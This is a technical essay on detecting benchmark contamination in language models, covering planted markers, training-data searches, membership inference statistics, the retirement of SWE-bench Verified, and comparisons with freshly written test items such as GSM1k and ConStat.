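The false positive rates follow from the random draws, so they hold for any model. The detection rates depend on how strongly a model has learned the planted answers. In these experiments, the models trained on the test alone, as the last step of training, which makes a marker easy to learn. In a real leak, the test may be mixed with far more other data and followed by much more training. Cheng and colleagues do not promise to detect every contaminated model and acknowledge that a developer may be able to remove such markers.

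Detection also improved with larger tests when the share of marked questions stayed fixed, since the models saw more examples of each phrase. In small tests, detection generally worked better with fewer phrases, because a model needs enough examples to learn each one.

Marked questions have wrong answer keys, so whoever computes the score must leave them out. Suppose a test has ten options per question and 10% of its questions are marked. If the marked questions were counted, a model that is right 80% of the time would score about 73%, because it would match the random key on only one marked question in ten.

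### False alarms across many models

If a check has a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, running it on 100 models that were never trained on the test gives up to a 10% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. Requiring seven matches out of eight keeps that chance below 1 in 10,000.

Errors can also occur together, because all the models face the same draw. When Cheng and colleagues used one phrase in MMLU-Pro, two of the five untrained models matched it. Models often respond similarly, so a draw that produces a false match in one may do the same in others, and a second match is not independent confirmation. The evaluator can check for an unlucky draw by running the test on models that finished training before the test data's release; if they also match, the draw was unlucky.

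To prove that the planted answers came before the model's output, the test's author should publish a salted hash of the draws before releasing the test, and reveal the draws with any accusation.

### Strings for private items

Test authors often publish some items for practice and keep others private. For example, *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibaltu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents treat people differently by race and gender when they screen job applicants, decide on loans or prioritise patients. It has 84 invented cases, of which 48 are public and 36 private.

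According to an appendix, the same 28-character string is in the public repository and on every private item. Morla and colleagues reason that a model that reproduces the string may just have trained on the repository, but that if its developers never had access to the repository, the private items must have leaked. This second conclusion can rarely be drawn, because anyone can download the repository or copy its string to another site, and a developer that collects text from the web can hardly show that it never had the string. Reproducing a separate string that appears only on the private items would be better evidence of a leak.

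The test's operators use software to search the records that developers submit with their results, first for an exact copy of the string, then for near copies with up to about four changed characters. The software flagged none of 528 model outputs from prompts without the string. If those outputs are typical, the false positive rate is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. It is probably far lower, since the closest text had a similarity of only 0.31, and the threshold is 0.85.

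This search is less sensitive than asking a model for the string directly, because a model deciding on a loan is unlikely to print a string it has memorised. The string may also appear for innocent reasons, such as a submitter having pasted the repository into a prompt. Morla and colleagues call their string "a tripwire, not a contamination test".

An evaluator who sends the same private items to several developers can also put a different random string in each copy to help trace a leak.

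| Where the string appears | If a model recognises it, the likely source is |
|---|---|
| Public items | The public files, or a page that quotes them |
| Private items only | A leak of the private items |
| The copy sent to one developer | That developer's copy, or someone who received it from them |

Developers cannot use a secret string to filter their training data, because they do not know what to look for. A test author can put a public canary string in every file to allow filtering, and add secret random markers to the items to help detect whether a model was trained on them.

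### Markers in supplied data

A marker such as a canary string is useful only if someone other than the developer placed it in the data before the model was trained. If a bank adds a string to its 2,000 loan records on the day it hands them over, testing its model for the string cannot show whether the model had already trained on those loans. Even a string that has been in the bank's files for years proves little if the bank could have removed it before training.

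An evaluator who receives an existing dataset from the developer therefore cannot check the current model by adding markers, but can ask whether any of the data came from an outside source that marked it. For example, a credit bureau could add ten invented applicants to the records it sells for testing and decide each applicant's outcome by a coin toss. A model that had not trained on those records would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting all ten outcomes correctly. The bureau would have to make sure that nobody mistook the invented applicants for real people. A simple credit model also retains little about any single record, so failing to predict all ten outcomes would be weak evidence that it had not trained on the records.

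Markers are more useful to an evaluator who expects to test later versions of the model. The evaluator can draw new markers at random for each round and add them to private items before sending those items to the developer. The next version's response to the markers can then reveal that it was trained on them. That would be a good reason to retire the items, though a negative result does not make them safe to reuse.

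## Detecting from a model's behaviour that it was trained on the test

An evaluator who has no markers to look for can ask to search the model's training data for the test. Developers rarely allow this, so researchers have looked for signs that a model was trained on the test in how it responds to the test's text. These signs are harder to interpret than a match in the training data.

### Searching the training data

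An overlap search cuts each test item into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, and looks for training documents that contain the same runs. A 100-token question contains 81 runs of 20 tokens, and an exact copy matches all of them. If one token in the middle of the copy is changed, the 20 runs that include it no longer match but the other 61 still do, whereas a translation would match almost none.

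Searching for short runs of text produces false alarms, because common phrases appear in many documents, while searching for long runs misses edited copies. Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability* that the GPT-3 report and a study of the web corpus C4 used different run lengths and cleaned the text differently, so their results are not directly comparable. Results also depend on how a search measures overlap. If a forum page of 5,000 tokens quotes a whole 300-token question, only 281 of the page's 4,981 runs of 20 tokens (6%) come from the test. A filter based on the share of the page that matches would keep the page, while one based on the share of the question would find a perfect match.

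If the developer runs the search, the evaluator can check it by adding control passages to the list, such as paragraphs from old Wikipedia articles that are almost certainly in the training data. A search that misses several of these passages would probably have missed the test too. Even a sound search will usually miss reworded questions and the documents that questions were based on.

Anthropic filtered the training data for Claude Opus 4.5, then searched what remained for fragments of the tests' questions, answers and descriptions. It reported low contamination for many of the tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

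Finding test items in a model's training data does not show that they raised its score. CharXiv Reasoning is a test with questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic had filtered the test's images out of the training data for Claude Mythos Preview, but a text search showed that most of the question-and-answer pairs were still there. To check whether memorisation had raised the score, Anthropic altered 100 items so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two rival models all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, and Anthropic concluded that memorisation probably added little. However, the altered items may have been slightly easier, which would hide a small benefit from memorisation.

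Anthropic also found that the training data contained many images from MMMU-Pro, a test built largely from exams and textbooks. It could not easily write equivalent questions for that test, so it left the score out of its report.

### Unusually high token probabilities

An evaluator who cannot see the training data can try membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a given text. Many methods use token probabilities. Training on a text makes its tokens more probable, so a model that assigns a text unusually high probabilities may have trained on it.

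Most tokens are easy to predict in any text, so an average over all of them is not very informative. Min-K%, a method by Weijia Shi and colleagues, averages only the least probable k% of tokens:

score = (1/m) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

The score is the average log probability of the m least probable tokens, where m is k% of the text's length in tokens. Suppose a model splits "The branch opened in a former bakery in Utrecht." into ten tokens, counting the full stop. With k at 20, the score depends on the two least probable tokens. If the model gives "bakery" a probability of 0.02 and "Utrecht" 0.005, the score is (−3.9 − 5.3) / 2, or −4.6. A model that had trained on the sentence might give them 0.4 and 0.3, for a score of −1.1.

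A score near zero may also mean only that the text is predictable. Legal boilerplate and multiplication tables are easy to predict even for a model that never trained on those particular copies. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of both Min-K% and the plain average. Another method partly corrects for predictability by comparing the text's probability with how much zlib, a file compression program, can shrink it.

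Braun cites a study by Michael Duan and colleagues, who tried several such methods on language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The methods did barely better than chance at distinguishing texts in the training data from texts that the corpus's makers had held back from the same collection. Duan and colleagues attributed this to the size of the corpus, which the models had gone through about once, and to near-duplicates, which make it hard to tell texts inside the corpus from texts outside it.

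### A preference for the published order

A test by Yonatan Oren and colleagues uses the order of the items instead of their wording. In many test files the order is arbitrary, so a model that never trained on the file has no reason to prefer it. The evaluator joins all the items in their published order and adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens:

ln p(file) = Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

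The evaluator then shuffles the items many times and repeats the calculation for each shuffled file. The p-value is

(1 + number of shuffled files that score at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If one of 99 shuffled files beats the published order, the p-value is 2/100, or 0.02.

If a file is too long for the model's input, the evaluator could split it into 20 blocks and compare the published order with one shuffle in each block. For a model that never trained on the file, each comparison is a coin toss, and the published order would win 15 or more of the 20 about 2% of the time.

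Predictable text does not cause false alarms here, because every file contains the same items. The p-value is valid for any model as long as the published order was arbitrary. But a bank's file may list its loans by date, and a model might assign a higher probability to a chronological list than to a shuffled one even if it never trained on the file. Test authors can prevent this by shuffling the items before publishing them, which makes the order a random marker like those in the previous section.

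As Braun notes, the test detects training on the dataset as a file. It cannot detect contamination from reworded items, a copy in a different format, or items that reached the training data one at a time.

### How much neighbouring documents help

Context tests compare a model's predictions for a text with and without related documents in front of it. A few patents show a model the vocabulary and phrasing of patents, so they usually help it predict another patent. If the model has already memorised that patent, the others add little and may even interfere. One version, called CoDeC, measures the change at each token:

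change = ln p(token | related documents, the tokens before it) − ln p(token | the tokens before it)

If related documents raise a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the change in its natural log-probability is +0.69. If the model already gave the token a probability of 0.9 and the documents lower it to 0.85, the change is −0.06.

Lau and colleagues adapted the idea for evaluators who can see only a model's output. They give the model the text up to a chosen position and ask for the next token, once with related documents in front and once without. They then count the positions where the documents turned a wrong prediction into a right one (helped) and where they did the reverse (hurt). The contamination score is

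hurt / (helped + hurt)

For a patent in the training data of a small open model, the documents helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11, which gives 11/13, or 0.85. For a patent from 2025, they helped at 10 and hurt at 1, which gives 1/11, or 0.09.

The predictions change at only about a tenth of positions, so Lau and colleagues pick positions where the text and the related documents share words. This takes about a third as many queries as picking positions at random. They test 100 documents from each dataset at up to 16 positions each, with two queries per position, which comes to at most 3,200 queries per dataset.

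They tried the method on 11 open base models (models not further trained as chatbots) whose training data is public. For each model, they scored datasets from its training data and others they took to be outside it. The table compares their method with four that need token probabilities. For the last column, they set each method's threshold so that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the outside datasets.

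| Method | AUC for whole datasets | AUC for single documents | Training datasets detected, out of 129 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of log-probabilities | 0.59 | 0.59 | 21 |
| Min-K% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 16 |
| zlib | 0.76 | 0.77 | 26 |
| CoDeC | 0.96 | 0.86 | 110 |
| Lau and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.78 | 116 |

The method works much better on whole datasets than on single documents. At a 5% false positive rate per document, it detected only 17% of the training documents, so an evaluator cannot use it to identify which items leaked.

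Of the method's nine false alarms in 179 tests on outside datasets, six came from the same collection of 2025 patents, tested on different models. The 179 tests used fewer than 20 distinct datasets, so the 5% rate is an unreliable guide to how often the method would wrongly flag a new kind of text. The score also depends on how accurate the model already is. Documents can hurt only correct predictions and help only wrong ones, so text that is easy to predict can look as if the model trained on it.

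### Five commercial models

Lau and colleagues then tried their method on five commercial models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-k2.6. None of the audits gave a clear result. Together they cost at most $133.

The method needs a model to continue a text, but commercial chatbots tend to reply to the text instead. Lau and colleagues used prefill, which lets the user write the beginning of the model's answer. On open models, this produced the expected next token at 73% of positions. But the two Claude models still replied in an assistant's voice in 93% of the queries without related documents, and the expected token appeared at about 1% of positions. Lau and colleagues call those audits unreliable. Some providers have since removed prefill from newer models.

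The DeepSeek and Kimi models did continue the text, but datasets they had probably trained on scored about the same as text from 2026. The provider of Kimi-k2.6 did not allow a temperature of 0, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for the similar scores, since raising the temperature to 1 on open models lowered the AUC for single documents only from 0.81 to 0.77.

Lau and colleagues suggest that the models are too capable for the detection test. A strong model predicts common text correctly with or without related documents, so few predictions change. If predictions change at 10% of 1,600 positions, the score is calculated from 160 changes and has a standard error of about four percentage points. If they change at 1%, it is calculated from 16 and the standard error is over 12 points. On all five models, MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that has been online for years, scored no higher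 than the 2026 text. This is probably because the detection test is insensitive, not because MMLU was absent from the training data.

The comparison text was also weak. One dataset contained only 25 competition problems, and two developers had not said when their models' training data ended. If those models had trained on some of the 2026 text, the difference Lau and colleagues were looking for would have been smaller.

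### From familiar text to an inflated score

Suppose a model assigns much higher probability to the text of 500 history questions from 2021 than to the text of 500 questions written this year. An evaluator needs four premises to conclude that training on the 2021 questions inflated the model's score on them.

| Premise | How it can fail | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model really does respond differently to the two sets | The sample is small, or few tokens are informative | More items |
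| A model that trained on neither set would respond to both alike | The sets differ in date, subject or style | A random choice of which items to publish |
| The model trained on the test items themselves | It trained on a source document or on similar questions | A search of the training data |
| That training raised the score | The model saw the questions without answers, or too few copies | Scores on fresh items |

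The second premise is the most problematic. This year's questions may refer to recent books and use recent phrases, which would make them less predictable to any model whose training ended last year. Debeshee Das and colleagues found that this is a serious problem in several datasets that researchers use to compare membership inference methods. According to Braun, the texts inside and outside the training data came from different periods, and a classifier could tell them apart with a high AUC without using the model.

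A crude rule can score well without using any information about the model. For example, if 80% of the newer texts mention a recent year and 5% of the older texts do, guessing that every text without a recent year was in the training data gives an AUC of 0.875.

Braun gives an example of how much the comparison text matters. Liu and colleagues trained a detector on a model's internal numbers and reported an AUC of 0.70 on WikiMIA, one of the datasets split by date. They also tried it on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items, using comparison items from the same dataset. The AUC was then 0.54 for items the model had seen once and 0.52 for items seen twice. The two tests used different models, so date differences may not explain the whole drop.

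Jie Zhang and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion in their 2025 paper, *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove That a Model was Trained on Your Data*. To support an accusation, an evaluator needs to know the detection method's false positive rate, which is the share of models it would flag even though they had not trained on the text. Measuring that rate directly would require copies of the model trained in the same way but without that text, which are far too expensive for an outsider to produce. A rate measured on different text applies only if that text is comparable to the test data.

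This objection applies to Lau and colleagues' results. Most of their outside datasets are newer than the training data or come from other sources, which they list as a limitation. They reply that a difference in subject would not easily explain why related documents made predictions worse on the training data. That is a reasonable argument for memorisation in those experiments, but it doesn't establish the false positive rate for a new dataset. They accept that output alone cannot prove that a model was trained on particular data.

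Correcting for the differences between two sets of text is also hard. Braun estimated how much of the separation between them came from surface features and subtracted that amount. One audit then gave a p-value of 0.0075. But the estimate varied a lot depending on how Braun split the data, and accounting for this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745. The corrected method also found no contamination in models that researchers had deliberately trained on the test items.

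An evaluator can at least check whether the test and the comparison text are obviously different by running the classifier test for comparing samples on the texts alone. If the classifier can tell them apart, a membership inference result based on them is weak evidence that the model was trained on the test.

### Random choices and pooled evidence

The best answer to the objection is to make the comparison text comparable by design. A test's author could write 400 questions, publish a random 200 and keep the rest secret, so that the two sets differ only by chance. Randomly planted markers have the same advantage, as does the order test if the author has shuffled the items. All these methods have to be in place before training, so they seldom help with a dataset that a developer already holds.

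Pooling the evidence from many items is a reply to a different problem. Pratyush Maini and colleagues accept that membership is close to undetectable for a single text but show that weak signals can add up over a whole dataset. Suppose a detector has an AUC of only 0.55 for single items. If both sets contain n items and the model trained on neither, the AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about

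1 / √(6n)

An AUC of 0.55 is less than one standard error above chance when each set has 50 items, but almost four standard errors above chance when each has 1,000, because the standard error falls from 0.058 to 0.013.

Pooling items cannot make up for a poor comparison, however. If the evaluator wrote the 1,000 comparison items five years after the test, the same calculation would give a tiny p-value for a difference that might come entirely from when the two sets were written. An evaluator therefore needs both a large number of items and a random choice of which ones the model could have seen.

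Later training can also affect what a detector finds. Lau and colleagues could still detect 81 of 90 training datasets in open models that had been further trained as chatbots, with false alarms on 8 of 128 other datasets. But *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that later reinforcement learning can lower detectors' accuracy towards chance. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a modern reasoning model did not train on the test.

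### Reciting hidden answers

A model that was trained on a test can sometimes produce details that the question does not contain. An evaluator can ask the model for the test's hidden answer and judge how likely the model would have been to produce that answer without having seen it.

If a model reproduces a short answer that follows from the question, this is weak evidence that it was trained on the test, because a capable model could work the answer out. Reproducing a long comment that a programmer happened to write next to the code is better evidence. If a model had an even chance of guessing each word of a 13-word comment, it would get the whole comment right about once in 8,000 attempts.

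A correct answer after incorrect working is another sign that a model was trained on the test. In the previous section's example, Claude Opus 4.5 added two numbers and then gave an answer that was not their sum. The question asked for the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple, with the answer given as the sum of the reduced fraction's numerator and denominator. The model correctly counted 27,904 suitable sets out of 32,768, then wrongly subtracted one for the empty set, which its count had already excluded. It still gave the correct answer, 237 (the correct fraction reduces to 109/128, and 109 + 128 = 237), although nothing in its written working led to that number.

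Written working is an incomplete record of how a model reaches an answer, so the model could have found the fraction without writing it down. Anthropic's case for memorisation is much stronger because its search found copies of such questions and their solutions in the training data. An evaluator without access to the training data could compare how often a model gets from wrong working to a right answer on the test and on new questions of equal difficulty.

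Mistakes in a test can help in the same way as planted answers. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 20 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A model guessing at random would match 12 or more of the wrong answers about once in 1,000 tries, and a capable model should usually match fewer, because it should give the true answers. Many matches would suggest that the model had learned the key. The evaluator should first try the questions on models that predate the test, since the mistakes in the key may be common ones that a model could make without having seen it.

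### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because many of its tasks were faulty and because models had learned the answers. The tasks are old bugs in open-source software, so the human programmers' fixes are public.

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a new setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the setting was added around version 4.1 or 4.2. That information was in the software's release notes, so the model could have learned it without training on the benchmark.

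OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task: a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's description, the human-written fix and the hidden tests, and could ask up to 15 rounds of questions. Another model graded how much each answer revealed. GPT-5's questions might have given the answer away, so OpenAI also had the cases with the strongest signs of contamination checked for this, and its staff reviewed the examples it published.

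All three models reproduced the human repair or exact details of the description for some tasks, but some examples are stronger evidence of a leak than others. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but it could have learned them from the old public code, which contained them until the repair. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number and produced the new code from the repair, which is harder to explain without some exposure to the repair itself. OpenAI's examples establish that leaks occurred, but not how many points the leaks added to any model's score.

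The two faults in the benchmark made each other worse. If hidden tests require a name that the description never mentions, a model that has memorised the name has a large advantage over one that writes an equally good repair. OpenAI found evidence that models trained on the problems were more likely to succeed for this reason, and concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training.

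OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, as a replacement. OpenAI's check found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete repair. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew the recommendation because a review found that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

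If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% of all the tasks must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, or 10% of the total. The model may have memorised the solutions, but some tests were also too weak to catch an incomplete repair. Human reviewers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, which is nearly enough to account for that 10%. An evaluator who sees a model pass a broken task should therefore read its solution before suspecting contamination.

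### What developers' reports check

System cards are the reports that AI companies publish about new models. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept SWE-bench Verified and tried to measure how much memorisation affected the result. A Claude model compared every solution with the human repair and estimated the probability that the solution was memorised, with instructions to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program looked for copied comments.

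Anthropic flagged a task if any attempt by any of the models it compared looked memorised, then recalculated the scores without the flagged tasks. No cut-off for the probability of memorisation is obviously right, so it did this across the whole range. At a cut-off of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three versions of SWE-bench. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which was 13 points on SWE-bench Verified, shrank by at most 3.5 points in any version.

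Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, but acknowledged a pattern that suggests some memorisation. When the flagged tasks were included again, Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed about the same while the older models' rates fell, as one would expect if Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder tasks.

The filter's results are good evidence about the lead over older models but weaker evidence about the 93.9% score. The filter detects copied code, so it could miss knowledge such as the name "edit_only", which helps a model pass without making its solution resemble the human one. Outsiders would need the solutions and the flagged tasks to check Anthropic's judgements.

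Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 no longer lists SWE-bench Verified. It reports SWE-bench Pro, on which Fable 5.1 scored 81.2%. For Humanity's Last Exam with web access, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the test, had another model search the transcripts for copied answers, and marked confirmed cases as wrong.

The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3%, without tools, on 49 research-level problems from ArXivMath. The benchmark's makers drew these problems from the abstracts of mathematics papers posted in June 2026, the month the model's training data ends. Anthropic says that some of the abstracts may have been in the training data and that it has not checked. Each problem is worth about two percentage points, so having memorised the results of five papers could raise the score by as much as ten points. Searching the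 June training data for the 49 abstracts would show how many were there.

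## Comparing the supplied test with freshly written items

An evaluator can check whether a model scores as well on new items as on the supplied set, even without knowing whether the model was trained on the supplied items. The evaluator writes or commissions the new items to the same specification, then runs the model on both sets. If the two sets are equally hard and come from the same population, the scores should differ only by chance.

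Suppose a model gets 90% of 1,000 supplied items right but only 84% of 500 fresh ones. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 500)

or 1.9 percentage points, so the gap of six points is about 3.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than twice in 1,000 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 10 points.

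The evaluator cannot tell from the gap alone what caused it. The developer may have picked items the model got right, the model may have learned the answers in training, or its training data may have included close copies of the supplied items. But the comparison does not require access to the source pool, the training data or token probabilities, and the 84% score on the fresh items is a usable estimate of the model's accuracy.

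If the model had scored 89% on the fresh items, the supplied set could still overstate its accuracy by up to about four points. A small gap between the two scores also would not rule out heavy training on that kind of question. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on rewritten puzzles, its score rose about as much on puzzles it had not been trained on, so fresh puzzles of the same kind would have shown no gap.

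Smaller gaps between the supplied and fresh scores take many more fresh items to detect. With 1,000 supplied items, about 360 fresh ones give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of six percentage points, but the same chance of detecting a three-point gap requires about 4,600.

### Whether the fresh items are equally hard

The six points may also come from errors in the fresh items. If 5% of them had a wrong answer key and none of the supplied items did, a model that is right 90% of the time would score about 85.5% on the fresh set. Even experts make such mistakes, as happened with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports an initial estimate that 7% of the problems were faulty. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a revision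 in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them, correcting 135 problems and removing 12.

An evaluator can check difficulty by giving both sets to solvers who cannot have benefited from the suspected fault.

| Control | Why it helps | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People who have seen neither set | They did not train on the test | People and models may find different things hard |
| Models older than the supplied items | They cannot have learned the answers | They may be too weak to solve either set |
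| Other developers' current models | Their ability is closer to that of the model under test | They may have trained on the test too, if it was public |

Other developers' models are especially useful as controls when the supplying developer has never shared its test set, because they are very unlikely to have trained on it. The same items also tend to be hard for different developers' models. When Epoch sorted its past FrontierMath runs into six groups, 140 of the 165 problems that any model had solved had each been solved by at least two groups. The main exception was the only model with web search, which solved 14 problems that no other model solved, so a control model should have the same tools as the model under test.

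The evaluator can then subtract the control's gap from the gap under suspicion, a method called difference-in-differences. If a rival model scores 80% on the supplied items and 77% on the fresh ones, the calculation is

(90 − 84) − (80 − 77) = 3 points

The standard error is now about three points if the two models' errors are unrelated, and somewhat less if they tend to fail on the same items. Chance could easily explain the gap that had looked like clear evidence of inflation.

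Subtracting percentage points assumes that harder items lower every model's score by the same number of points, which is unlikely near the top of the scale. The rival's odds of a correct answer fell from 4:1 to about 3.3:1. The same proportional fall in odds would take a model from 90% to 88.3%, so difficulty would explain only 1.7 of the six points, leaving 4.3 unexplained.

*CoEval* (2026) reports such a comparison. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, to memorise 200 public science questions, then tested it on those and on 100 fresh ones.

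| Model | Public questions | Fresh questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model after memorising | 100% | 74% | 26 points |
| Same model before memorising | 62.5% | 53% | 9.5 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 81% | 3.5 points |

The small model ranked above GPT-4o mini on the public questions but below it on the fresh ones. Subtracting the untrained version's gap between the two sets leaves about 16 points, which the researchers attribute to memorisation. With GPT-4o mini as the control, the figure would be 22.5. The untrained version is the better control, but an outsider will rarely have one. With so few questions, the standard error of the 16 points could be as high as seven or eight. The training also raised the score on the fresh questions by 21 points, so a good deal of what the model learned carried over.

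### A thousand new school problems

GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, and developers went on to quote scores on it for almost every language model. In the best-known comparison with freshly written items, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a new set called GSM1k to find out how far those scores could be trusted. They reported the work in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers.

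People wrote all the problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps to solve, and wrote a new one with the same number. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed a check in which another person solved the problem without seeing the intended answer. A further audit left 1,375. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than the GSM8K problems. Because language models struggle with large numbers, the researchers discarded more problems until the answer sizes matched, which left 1,205.

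They then tested in three ways whether GSM1k matched GSM8K. First, they showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, and paid them for picking out the GSM1k problem. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Second, another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.1 from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. Finally, two models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

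The first result is persuasive evidence that the two sets are similar in style. The other two are weaker evidence that they are similar in difficulty, because 14 people are too few to detect a small difference and models that old solve few problems of this kind. Zhang and colleagues describe the two sets as highly similar but not identical.

The worst models scored about 8% lower on the new problems. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and of Mistral's models did worse on them, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less strongly. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems. With sets of this size, the standard error of one model's gap is just under two points at 70% accuracy, so a drop of two or three points in a single model could easily be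 chance, but the same drop in nearly every member of a family is harder to explain that way.

Memorised test items explain only part of the gap between scores on GSM8K and scores on freshly written items. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was loose. One of the models with the largest gaps assigned the text fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned GSM8K's lines of reasoning from another model that had scored its work during training. The Llemma models showed almost no gap, although their training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Developers may also have collected training data that resembled the benchmark, or picked the version of a model that scored best on it.

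A model that scores lower on new problems than on the original test can still be good at arithmetic. Phi-2's score dropped 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

### Predicting the score from other models

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, objected that GSM1k came without a statistical test and that slight differences between the two sets might explain part of the gaps. Their method uses a group of reference models to predict how a model should score on the original test, given its score on the comparison test:

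excess = actual score on the original test − predicted score

ConStat predicts a model's score on the original test by rank. Suppose four reference models score 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% on the fresh items, and the four scores on the original test, also in order, are 58%, 66%, 75% and 84%. A model that scores 70% on the fresh items matches the third score, so its predicted score on the original is 75%. If it scores 85%, the excess is ten points. ConStat fits a smooth curve through such pairs of scores, so it does not assume that a harder test lowers every model's score by the same number of points. It then resamples the items and the reference models many times to measure how much the excess varies and calculate a p-value. In the paper's own illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison test, which predicts 37% on the original, but it scores 72%, an excess of 35 points.

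Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination as this excess, whatever produced it. Their definition covers cases where a developer chose among models by their benchmark scores, but not cases where a model saw the test without gaining from it. That suits an evaluator who only needs to know whether to believe a score, but contamination in this sense does not show that the test was in the training data.

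The choice of comparison test determines what an excess means.

| Comparison test | What an excess suggests |
|---|---|
| The original questions, reworded | The model learned the exact wording |
| New questions of the same kind | It learned those particular questions |
| A different test of the same skill | Its gains are confined to one benchmark |

To test ConStat, the researchers trained 61 models on half of a benchmark, using either the original questions or reworded copies. They used the other half to measure how much this training had inflated each score. With new questions as the comparison, ConStat caught 60 of the 61 models and missed one that had gained only about five points. Its estimates closely followed the true inflation. The best of the older methods, which look for signs that a model has seen the text before, caught 70%, and only with thresholds tuned on data that an outsider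 would not have.

ConStat estimated Mistral 7B's excess on GSM8K at about eight points, which supports what Zhang and colleagues found for the Mistral family. It found no significant excess for Phi-2 when it compared against new questions of the same kind.

With a different benchmark as the comparison, Phi-2's excess on GSM8K was 39 points. Dekoninck and colleagues do not accept that figure as it stands. GSM8K lets a model write out its working, whereas the other test required an immediate choice between options, and Phi-2 was a small model trained to reason in writing. Reference models can correct for a difference in difficulty that affects all models equally, but not for a change of format that helps some models more than others.

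The method has two other weaknesses. If the reference models also benefited from the test, the excess measures only how much more the suspect model benefited. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new questions, and they are probably easier for it than for other models, so the method could not give a reliable result for GPT-4 Turbo.

### Altered items

Changing existing items takes less work than writing new ones, and each altered item has an original of nearly equal difficulty to compare it with. The evaluator can reword a question and keep the answer, or change a number so that the answer changes too. Some benchmarks store each question as a small program that produces a new version for every test, though all the versions follow the same template.

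Matching also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a model gets 450 of 500 originals right and 420 of the altered versions. If the two sets were unrelated, this six-percentage-point gap would be 2.8 standard errors. Because the items are matched, the evaluator can compare the answers pair by pair. If the model got only the original right in 40 pairs and only the altered version right in 10, the same gap is 4.3 standard errors, because the other 450 pairs have the same result on both versions and add no noise.

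Altering test items can fail to reveal a leak, because the leaked material may still raise the model's score. In Singh's 2026 experiment, a leaked fact still added 3 to 6 points after the task's structure had changed. In ConStat's trials, among models found to have memorised GSM8K, the score inflation measured with new questions was on average 2.3 times that measured with reworded ones, so rewording alone would have revealed less than half of it.

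A good result on altered items can still be informative. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem by the mathematician Joel Hass, then solved a harder formulation he suggested. A memorised answer to the original would not have been enough, though this is only one problem.

### Items from before and after training

When test items are dated, the evaluator can compare a model's score on items from before its training data ends with its score on later ones. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) did this for questions that ask a model to estimate the probability of an event. Every model with enough earlier questions did better on them, by as much as 26 percentage points. Models that run in the cloud led models that run on a local computer by 35.8% on the full set, but by only 8.9% on questions whose outcomes the models could not have learned.

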